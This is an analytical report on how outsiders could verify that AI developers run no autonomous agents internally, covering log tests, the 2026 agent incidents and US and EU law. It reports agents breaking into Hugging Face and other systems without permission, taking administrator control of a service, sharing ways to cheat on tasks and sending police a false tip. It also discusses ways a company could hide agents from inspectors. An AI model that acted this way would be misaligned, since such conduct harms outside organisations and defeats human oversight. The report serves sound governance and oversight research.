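# Verifying that AI developers are not running autonomous agents internally

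## Agents inside AI developers and what a tool-only rule would forbid

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable AI models sell agents to customers and also use them internally to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Some people who think this is dangerous would let companies keep building AI tools but forbid autonomous agents. A company could break such a rule without selling or releasing anything, by using agents for its own coding, research or operations. To enforce the rule, someone outside the company would have to confirm that it was not running agents internally.

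### One model, two uses

Suppose a company runs a coding model on its own servers. An engineer types the first line of a function and asks the model to complete it. She reads and edits the dozen lines it returns, pastes them into a file and decides what to do next. She has used the model as a tool, meaning an AI system that answers a bounded request and leaves the next step to a person.

At six in the evening she gives the same model, on the same servers, a different kind of instruction, to find out why the new training method is unstable and fix it, and then goes home. Over the next eight hours the model takes several hundred actions. It reads code, writes and runs an experiment, abandons one explanation and tries another. By two in the morning it has produced a fix and a written report. The system was an agent for those eight hours because nobody approved any of its steps.

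The model was the same in the morning and the evening, but the small, ordinary program around it had changed. A model on its own only produces text. In the morning, the program displayed that text and stopped. In the evening, the program searched the text for a request to act, such as opening a file or running a command, carried out the request, added the result to the text and called the model again. It repeated this loop until the model's output marked the task as finished. A competent programmer can write a crude version of the loop in an afternoon.

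Both episodes count as internal deployment, the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company releases it. A tool-only rule is a law, treaty or commitment that permits AI tools and forbids autonomous agents. It would allow the morning's work but not the evening's. Verification means gathering evidence that gives an outsider justified confidence that the company is keeping the rule. Here, the evidence must show that there are no eight-hour runs at a company where engineers legally request thousands of completions a day from the same model.

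### What the proposals ask for

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues for keeping AI a tool in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised up to March 2025. He asks governments to close what he calls the gates to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI, and in the summary he compares this to the limits that societies already place on nuclear weapons, weapons in space and eugenics. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives, he wants people to build many other forms of AI, along with the institutions to manage them. The appendixes cover compute accounting, which means tracking the computing work that AI chips do, and give an example of how a government might close a gate.

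Aguirre aims to prevent certain systems from being built at all, so his argument covers systems a company keeps for its own use as well as those it sells. But he would prohibit only systems that are autonomous, general and smarter than people all at once. The coding model in the example may not meet all three conditions, however well it works through the night. A tool-only rule in the sense used here is stricter, because it also forbids agents that don't meet all three.

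*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations and answer questions about it instead of acting in it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his colleagues suggest that human researchers could use it to speed up science, including AI safety research. They also suggest using it as a guardrail on agents that other people build despite the risks. They hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to support this approach, but a developer could adopt it in full and still run agents alongside Scientist AI. The guardrail would only be needed if such agents existed.

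A system designed to be non-agentic would make the inspector's job easier, but examining the system once would not be enough. Anyone can turn a question-answering system into an agent with a loop that asks it what to do next, has a program carry out the answer, and asks again. An inspector would still have to look for such loops.

### How much agents already do

Anthropic has published more than its rivals about its internal use of Claude, its family of models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 put the September share at over 90%.

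Leading research is different from writing code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, which is a reason to treat the 26% as a rough indication, but it is hard to doubt that the share rose.

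An outsider who knows only how much of a developer's code AI writes cannot tell whether the developer is running autonomous agents or its engineers are using AI as a tool. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites internal statistics from Google DeepMind's safety report. As of September, AI did most of the writing in 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of changes were fully autonomous, meaning that people gave fewer than three rounds of instruction. In the other 88.1%, a person still set the direction, corrected the model over several rounds or rewrote important parts by hand.

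Agents at Google DeepMind appear to do more than write code. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), a short news item, reports remarks made on the company's podcast by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of its Gemini models. He said that agents now control part of the computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and carry them out. The company has not disclosed what share of the budget the agents control.

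*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), the findings of a workshop, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in January 2026, reports that some observers take the use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software. An inspector does not need to settle that disagreement, because a tool-only rule that took effect now would interrupt work already under way in either case.

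### What a company would give up

How much a developer would lose by giving up its internal agents matters to verification, because a larger loss gives it more reason to cheat. At Anthropic, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes for a class of software errors in April 2026, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, but the agents designed every experiment.

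Estimates of the overall gain are less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed a different Anthropic survey in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that this survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. That difficulty also applies to the March poll.

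A tool-only rule would leave some of the gain, since engineers could keep their code completions. Anthropic's code output offers a hint of how much. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, although staff were already using chatbots for snippets in the later part of that period. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024, and for the third quarter the October filing gave a multiple of more than 45. On this evidence, most of the increase came after the company moved from tools to agents. This does not prove that agents caused it, because the models also improved a great deal in those years, and a 2026 model that only made suggestions would surely be more useful than its 2024 predecessor. Lines of code are also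 a poor measure of value, as Anthropic concedes.

Google's public position is less clear. The contents of its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), list as a finding that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. A month later, Kavukcuoglu said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google could give up its agents with little effect on its progress if the report is right, but not if Kavukcuoglu is.

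There is a way for both to be partly right, and 凤凰网 points to it: Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If agents make a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If agents can speed up the work that fills half of a project's schedule, and the other half is spent waiting for training runs to finish and chips to arrive, a fourfold gain on the first half makes the whole project only 1.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the pace. The one-half share is an illustration, as nobody has published the real share. But a company moving 1.6 times as fast as a law-abiding rival would quickly pull ahead, so even the modest estimates leave a strong motive to keep the agents running.

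### Why internal use is the hardest case

Outsiders learn most of what they know about an AI system because it is a product. Customers complain about it, researchers buy access and probe it, and regulators know from its release date when to start looking. An agent that works only for its developer has no customers, release date or public interface. In its chart of code output, Anthropic marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's later release, and between such dates only insiders can observe what a model is doing. Many legal duties also begin at release, a gap that Kwon and Casper examine in their legal analysis of internal deployment. If a rule made a company wait before using a new model internally, the waiting period would start on a day that only the company knew.

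The morning and evening uses in the example look the same in every respect that an inspector could easily check. A ban on a chemical weapon gives inspectors a substance to look for, but here the model and the chips are legal, and both uses consist of inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. An agent that works all night produces far more text than one completed function, but so do a few thousand engineers asking for completions, and a meter on the data centre's power supply would not distinguish them. The loop that distinguishes the agent from the tool can run on an ordinary office computer, without an AI chip, and send requests to the servers just as an engineer's editor does.

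Companies often replace models, instructions and permissions, and each change can turn a system that passed inspection into one that would fail. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and, by the company's estimate, about a quarter by August. In the six months to May, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points to 76%. An engineer who has to correct a model at every turn is using it as a tool. Once the corrections become unnecessary, she can stop making them, and the tool becomes an agent without anyone installing new software.

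The hardest problem is that the company holds all the records, including the logs, the code, the schedules of who used which chips, and the staff's messages about them. To learn how AI was changing its own work, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length and studied internal usage data from Claude Code. No outsider could have done any of that without the company's consent. Every figure given above about internal use also came from a developer, which chose what to count, how to count it and whether to publish it. Anthropic acknowledges that the world today "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The figures aren't necessarily false, since a company that publishes them voluntarily has little reason to hide its agents and some reason to boast of them. Under a tool-only rule, the company would have a reason to hide its agents, and it would still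 control the records.

### A test for the logs

Logs are time-stamped records of what people asked of a model, what it produced and what the surrounding program then did. An inspector who has obtained them still needs a way to tell tools from agents. She could mostly do this by measuring three things: how many actions the system took between one human input and the next, what permissions it had, and how broad its goal was.

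Counting actions is the most mechanical part. An action is anything the program does in response to the model's output, such as editing a file or launching an experiment. Permissions determine how much those actions could affect: a system that can only display text to an engineer can affect far less than one that can spend computing budget or start further agents. To measure breadth, the inspector could use a scale that Anthropic uses to describe the growing responsibilities of its staff. At the lowest level, the task is to fix a broken export button. At a higher level, it is a goal with no method attached, such as investigating why the network slows down under heavy load. At the top, it is to work out what the team should build next quarter.

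None of these three properties is enough on its own to identify an agent. A script that renames a variable in 3,000 files takes thousands of actions without human input, but programmers have used such scripts for decades. A command to delete a database requires sweeping permission, but it is a single action that a person chose. A question about how to make training more stable is broad, but if the system only produces a page of text for an engineer to read, it is a tool. The inspector should suspect an agent when a system takes many actions in a row, has the power to change things, and has a goal that leaves the method up to the model.

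Setting the thresholds is a matter of judgement, made harder because how much an agent does depends partly on who is using it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. It also found that Claude does more work per instruction for people with more expertise. The best engineers would therefore be the first to exceed a fixed limit on actions, even if they used the same software as everyone else.

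Google DeepMind already uses logs to measure autonomy, according to 凤凰网. It counts the human inputs for each code change and classes the change as autonomous if there were fewer than three. By that count, the morning's function, finished after one request, could be classed as autonomous work. The evening's research task would not be if the engineer had looked in every two hours and typed "carry on", because that makes four human inputs, even with perhaps a hundred actions between each. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule should therefore count actions per human input rather than human inputs per task.

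She must also make sure that the inputs come from people. Agents at Anthropic can now delegate hours of work to other agents, and the receiving agent's log may show a program's instruction where a person's would normally appear. Unless the log ties each instruction to a person's login, she could mistake a night of unattended work by fifty agents for work directed by people.

The harder evasion is to split the task. Suppose the evening's work took 400 actions. The company now has the program pause before each one and show it to an engineer, who clicks to approve it. The number of actions between human inputs drops to one, and each request, taken alone, is as narrow as a request to complete a function.

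| | Completing a function | Eight hours alone | The same eight hours in approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions between human inputs | One | Hundreds | One |
| Permissions | Show text to the engineer | Edit code, run experiments | Edit code, run experiments, one approval at a time |
| Breadth of the goal | One function | An open research question | Narrow at each step, open over the whole |

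Under the literal definition, the split version is not an agent, since a person approved each action. Whether it is one in substance depends on how much control the approvals gave that person. Four hundred approvals in eight hours allow 72 seconds for each. An engineer who spends all of that time reading what she approves has real control, but this takes her entire working day. If she oversees ten such sessions at once, she has about seven seconds for each action, so her approval is a formality.

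An inspector can look for signs that human approval is only a formality. Approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read, or a thousand in a row without a refusal or an edit, suggest that nobody is deciding anything. She can also group requests that touch the same files or belong to the same experiment, then check whether the person or the model proposed each next step. This check comes closest to distinguishing a tool from an agent, but it also produces the most disputes. A careful engineer who works through a hard problem in 400 small requests leaves much the same trail as one who clicks "approve" on 400 of the model's suggestions, and plenty of honest work lies in between, with the person choosing some steps and accepting others. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already has an automated Claude reviewer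 read proposed changes before they merge. Under a tool-only rule, every company would be under pressure to approve steps faster and with less scrutiny, even if nobody decided to cheat.

The test can only classify the logs that the inspector receives. The company writes the program that runs the agent's loop, and the same program writes the log. An engineer could delete a few lines and run an agent that leaves no log of its own. The inspector would learn of it only from some other record, such as one showing that the chips had done more work than the remaining logs account for.

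## The agent incidents of 2026: what developers knew about their own agents

An inspector who asks a company whether it runs agents is relying on the company to know. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each discovered that their agents had got into other organisations' computer systems, in some cases months earlier. All four companies permitted agents, and most of the incidents happened during testing or training, so none broke anything like a tool-only rule. But the discovery dates are good evidence of how far a developer's account of its own agents can be trusted, even when the developer is honest.

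### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran mainly on a research model that the company never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used.

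Two months earlier, in May, agents in training runs had started leaving one another notes on an internal software service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and the next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board, which other employees had seen weeks before.

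Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

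Even then it did not know the scale of the incident. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a METR review published in late August found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. People had previously believed there were one or two. The review also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board.

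### The months-long log review

At the end of July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face incident. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) quotes its qualification that this was "based on our review to date". In September, OpenAI's updates page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still described Hugging Face as the most severe case, though less severe cases kept appearing.

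About 100 people helped work out what had happened at Hugging Face and found signs of other incidents in the process, according to a Reuters investigation by Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. One person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September. The number was still rising as staff read through the logs, and the company expected the review to take months. By 25 September, more than 15 incidents were public. The difference between these figures is not a reliable count of undisclosed incidents, because outsiders had found many of the public cases and the larger figure is one anonymous person's estimate.

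The total also depends on what the searchers count. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face incident as a security problem, and only later as a case of models pursuing their tasks in ways it had not intended. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) recounts that the company's review came to include "agent spam", its term for material that agents post on other people's websites. A search for break-ins alone could have missed such posts.

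On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on health spending. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government inbox. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the incident on 23 September and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive that reporting it this way was unacceptable.

Seetharaman and colleagues also report that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from widening the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Either way, a company in this position has a motive not to look hard, since it may have to report what it finds and may face lawsuits over it.

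### Anthropic's searches and the Philadelphia tip

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was wrong because a mistake in the set-up of the tests, which an outside partner had built, had left the connection open.

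Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some involving websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

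The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipients of a false tip from one of Anthropic's agents. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, on Anthropic's instructions. It filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic did not find out for more than two months, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, who attributes this to the news site TechCrunch. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Until then, the police did not know about the tip, which was in the website's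 records as spam.

### From event to discovery

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a security test in May and Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The table lists this case with four of those above.

| Event in 2026 | Happened | Developer found out | Who found it | Outsiders told |
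|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters an outside organisation's systems | January | August | Anthropic staff collecting transcripts for METR | Public, 9 September |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | After 21 July | Google, in a search prompted by OpenAI's news | Public by late September |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI | Government, 10 September; public, 23 September |
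| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Mid-September or later | Anthropic | Police, 7 October; public, 9 October |

OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face break-in within nine days, with help from Hugging Face, which had its own security staff. Less conspicuous incidents took much longer to come to light. OpenAI told the Australian government about one 84 days after it happened, and Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about another after 81 days. For most of that time, neither company knew what had happened, because nobody had read the part of its records that contained the evidence.

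Outsiders found many of OpenAI's other incidents. A small group of investigators discovered that its agents had been using a mostly defunct German wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks, and Transluce, a research nonprofit, linked several more cases to the company. They could do this because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. An agent that rewrites its developer's training code leaves no such traces, and there is no outside victim to report a break-in. An inspector checking compliance with a tool-only rule would have to work without the kind of help that exposed many of the 2026 incidents.

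### When an honest "no" is false

If the inspector had visited OpenAI on 15 July and asked whether its agents had broken into another company, its leaders would have sincerely but wrongly said no. If she had asked whether any agents had reached the internet without permission, the answer would have depended on whom she asked, since one internal team had seen it happen in May. An executive's signed statement that the company runs no agents would have the same weakness, because it can be no more reliable than the company's search for them.

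An inspector should therefore ask what the company searched, how, and for what. Anthropic's September account is a good model because it gives the number of transcripts, the two stages of the search and the number flagged. It also reports that the search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works, but not strong evidence. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The four were also similar, all from tests by the same partner, and the people who designed the search already knew about them. The inspector could better estimate how much the search misses by having someone plant a few dozen varied agent sessions, without telling the searchers, and counting how many they found.

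In September Anthropic reported no other cases of similar or worse severity. The false tip was by then 53 days old and, by Mitchell's dating, still undiscovered. The statement was true, since a spam tip is far less serious than a break-in, but anyone who took it to mean that Claude had done nothing else would have been mistaken. Under a tool-only rule, the severity of an agent's actions would not matter, and the company would have to search for all agents, including those that did their work perfectly.

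### Why the logs have to survive

Anthropic could find the January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. OpenAI could reconstruct what single agents had done on particular days in May, long after the runs had ended. If the companies had deleted their logs after 30 days, they would still have had the records of the Hugging Face break-in when they looked, but not those of the other four events in the table. A 90-day limit would have preserved the Australian and Philadelphia records but not January's, which were at least six months old when Anthropic's staff found them. Under a tool-only rule, companies would probably have to keep logs for at least a year, because an inspector may have no reason to suspect anything until long after the fact.

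A retention rule would also have to specify which records to keep. Anthropic's wide search covered training environments, tests, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. A company that kept only the conversations between its employees and its models would lose the records of most of the relevant activity.

Old logs are useful only if nobody has altered them. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the service where they had left their messages, and an administrator can usually erase what a service holds. The company should therefore keep copies that neither the agents nor the engineers running them can edit. It could also give a regulator a hash of each day's logs, a short code computed from a file that can later show whether the file has changed. This would not reveal an agent whose activity was never logged.

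Keeping every log increases the risk of leaks and the amount to review. OpenAI's research agents work with anonymised data from ChatGPT users, and in September the company admitted that its agents had leaked 53 of those users' images. Logs of the agents' work may contain the same kind of data, and the longer the company keeps them, the more likely a leak becomes. Anthropic needed Claude to read 9.2 million transcripts, and an inspector might be uneasy about relying on the company's own model to check the company.

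### Would a ban leave fewer places to look?

These incidents happened at companies where agents are a normal part of the work. A ban would have made the developers' task easier in one respect, because the presence of any agent would have been a violation. When OpenAI's responders traced the June alert to an authorised test, they had to judge whether the agents' behaviour was bad enough to stop the test. Under a ban, they would not have had to make that judgement, and Anthropic would not have had to pick out a handful of bad runs from millions of permitted ones.

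OpenAI imposed a small ban of its own, with mixed results. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models behind the incident had stopped. On 29 July, the company found another checkpoint from that family (a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training) still in use at a low level. OpenAI deserves credit for finding it within a week, but for six days the company had wrongly believed that everything was shut down. It had good reason to be thorough, with teams across the company working on the response and reporting regularly to executives. The job was also narrower than enforcing a tool-only rule, because it covered one family of models rather than every program that might put a model in a loop.

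A ban would also make the remaining agents harder to notice. The alarms at OpenAI went off because agents were probing the network or had crashed a service. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). An agent that fixes bugs all night inside the folder it has permission to use would set off none of these alarms. The agents of 2026 also ran openly on authorised jobs that produced logs, while an employee who broke a ban would have a reason to avoid creating logs.

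Some of the places to look for agents are outside the company. Irregular, a security startup, was running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies. A developer could remove every agent from its own servers and still have some running at a contractor.

The effect of the ban depends heavily on whether it covers testing. Developers run their models as agents partly to learn what the models could do if someone gave them a goal and ran them in a loop, and regulators would presumably still want to know that about a model sold as a tool. If the ban exempts such tests, the company will keep running agents in the part of its business where OpenAI and Anthropic lost track of theirs, and it can label forbidden research as a test. Without an exemption, nobody will be able to measure how dangerous a permitted tool becomes when someone runs it as an agent.

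## Laws and bills on internal use in the United States and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union all let AI companies run agents internally, but each requires some companies to tell a regulator about the risks of doing so. These laws are the closest thing now in force to a system for learning what developers do with unreleased models. They weren't written to confirm that a company is running no agents, and they would do that badly. But a tool-only rule would probably reuse their reporting procedures, so what regulators learn through them matters.

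### Who reports what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which analyses the American and European rules as they stood in January 2026, finds that the two acts treat internal use almost identically.

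Both state laws put their main duties on "large frontier developers", broadly the biggest companies training the most capable models. Each of these companies must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every quarter. It must publish a more specific report on each new model only when it makes the model available to someone else.

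The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out what its signatories must do. The Act was written with products in mind, so its reach over internal use depends on interpretation. It defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use", which Kwon and Casper read as covering internal deployment within the EU. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the law) adds that a model built into a system that is put into service should count as placed on the market. On that reading, the Act covers an unreleased model that a company has connected to its own code and servers.

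The Code asks for two kinds of document, a Safety and Security Framework that describes the company's processes at a high level and a much more detailed Model Report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, and Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal system, regulators would mainly see the framework. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a regulator could argue that the Model Report is due as well.

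| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers with models in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Routine reports touching internal use | Public framework, confidential quarterly summary | Public framework, confidential quarterly summary | Framework; Model Report for models on the market |
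| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Not part of Kwon and Casper's comparison |
| Check on what the company reports | No independent check | No independent check | Mostly self-reporting; regulators can request more documents |

Both states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the company must say whether the incident involved internal use. These deadlines do little good until somebody notices the incident, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed, and an agent that quietly does good research may never cause an incident.

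### Unclear scope, fixed dates and missing information

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the laws. The most obvious is that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". Section 22757.12(a)(4) of SB 53 requires a company to review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and the RAISE Act uses the same phrase. The word could refer to the hours of use, the number of systems connected to the model, or how much the company relies on the results. A company that lets fifty engineers try a new agent for a month could call this an experiment, and a regulator would have little basis in the text to object.

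A tool-only rule wouldn't need the word, but it would need a definition of an agent, which could be just as easy to dispute. It would probably also need an exemption for research or testing. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this covers models built for safety experiments, and that using AI to speed up the development of a commercial model should not qualify. They are probably right, but the boundary is untested, and a company whose agents design experiments would call that work research.

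The second gap is that companies normally assess a product at a fixed point, such as its release, but an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be capable of much more, yet the company need not have disclosed anything, because it wrote its own criteria for which changes are big enough to report. The next quarterly summary may include little about these changes.

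The Code of Practice handles the change from tool to agent better than the state laws do. Its Measure 7.6 ties updates of the Model Report to material changes in what a model can do, and lists access to additional tools and more inference compute as examples. Both change when a developer runs a model in a loop overnight, so the Code comes close to identifying the point when a tool becomes an agent. However, the company decides whether a change is material. It could connect a model to a code editor one week, a test server the next and a training cluster the third, and judge each step immaterial.

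Regulators still have limited information, because the quarterly reports under section 22757.12(d) of SB 53 and its New York counterpart are summaries. They need not include the test results, methods or logs behind the company's conclusions, and neither law provides an independent way to check the reports. California and New York can share them with other parts of government, but those officials will see the same summaries. Kwon and Casper note that America's nuclear regulator, by contrast, keeps inspectors at power plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

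Even accurate summaries wouldn't be enough to check a tool-only rule. They cover catastrophic risk, and a company could write a truthful one without saying how many agents it runs or for how long. "We use our models to help with research and judge the risk of losing control of them to be low" could describe a company whose engineers use code completion or one running ten thousand agents. An inspector would need a report on how the company uses its models, whatever the company thinks of the risk.

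### Needing the evidence in order to ask for it

Kwon and Casper argue that these problems are circular. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a company's activity, then demands information, judges whether the company has complied and punishes it if it hasn't. With internal AI systems, the regulator may be unable to complete the first step. To show that the law applies, it needs to know how much compute went into training a model, what the model can do and what the company uses it for. But it has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

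The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. But the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to the system outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model used only internally. A company could refuse to comply for years, and the department might find out only from a whistleblower or when the model is eventually released.

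The RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with an office of New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. These filings give the office a list of developers, so it doesn't have to find them all itself. If it later finds an unregistered developer, it only has to show that the company was covered and didn't file, not that the model was dangerous.

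But the register doesn't list a company's internal systems or their capabilities, and renewal every two years is slow when a model's role in a company's research can grow as fast as Claude's did in 2026. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and a company determined to hide would not register.

The circularity is less of an obstacle with the best-known developers. OpenAI and Google are already known to train frontier models, so a legislature could give an inspector power over them from the first day, without a register. The problem is greater for an unknown company, or for an unknown system inside a famous one. Even a regulator with every legal power over OpenAI in May 2026 would still have had to know about a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used.

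Kwon and Casper consider several remedies, including changing what triggers the duties. The trigger could be what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the right systems but depend on companies to describe them honestly. The trigger could instead be a mechanical threshold, such as a total amount of inference compute, which would be easier to verify but might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A tool-only rule could use both. A compute threshold could determine which companies have to open their records, and the inspector could then check those records for agents, which the threshold cannot distinguish from tools.

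### What a fuller report would contain

Charnock and colleagues, at MATS Research in Berkeley, try to fill in what the laws leave vague. They propose 15 questions for developers to answer about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internally deployed models. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This definition would also suit a tool-only rule, because a definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public version of Claude that was rewriting Anthropic's training code.

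Several of the questions cover information an inspector would want, such as what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, how the expert reviews them, and what share of the company's internal inference goes to these models. The most useful question is whether models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours (such as fixing a training problem overnight) or days.

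The word "generally" would allow an answer that leaves out long runs. A company whose engineers request thousands of code completions a day could truthfully answer "seconds" even if fifty agents also ran every night, because the completions would far outnumber the long runs. An inspector should ask how long the longest runs lasted and how many exceeded some limit.

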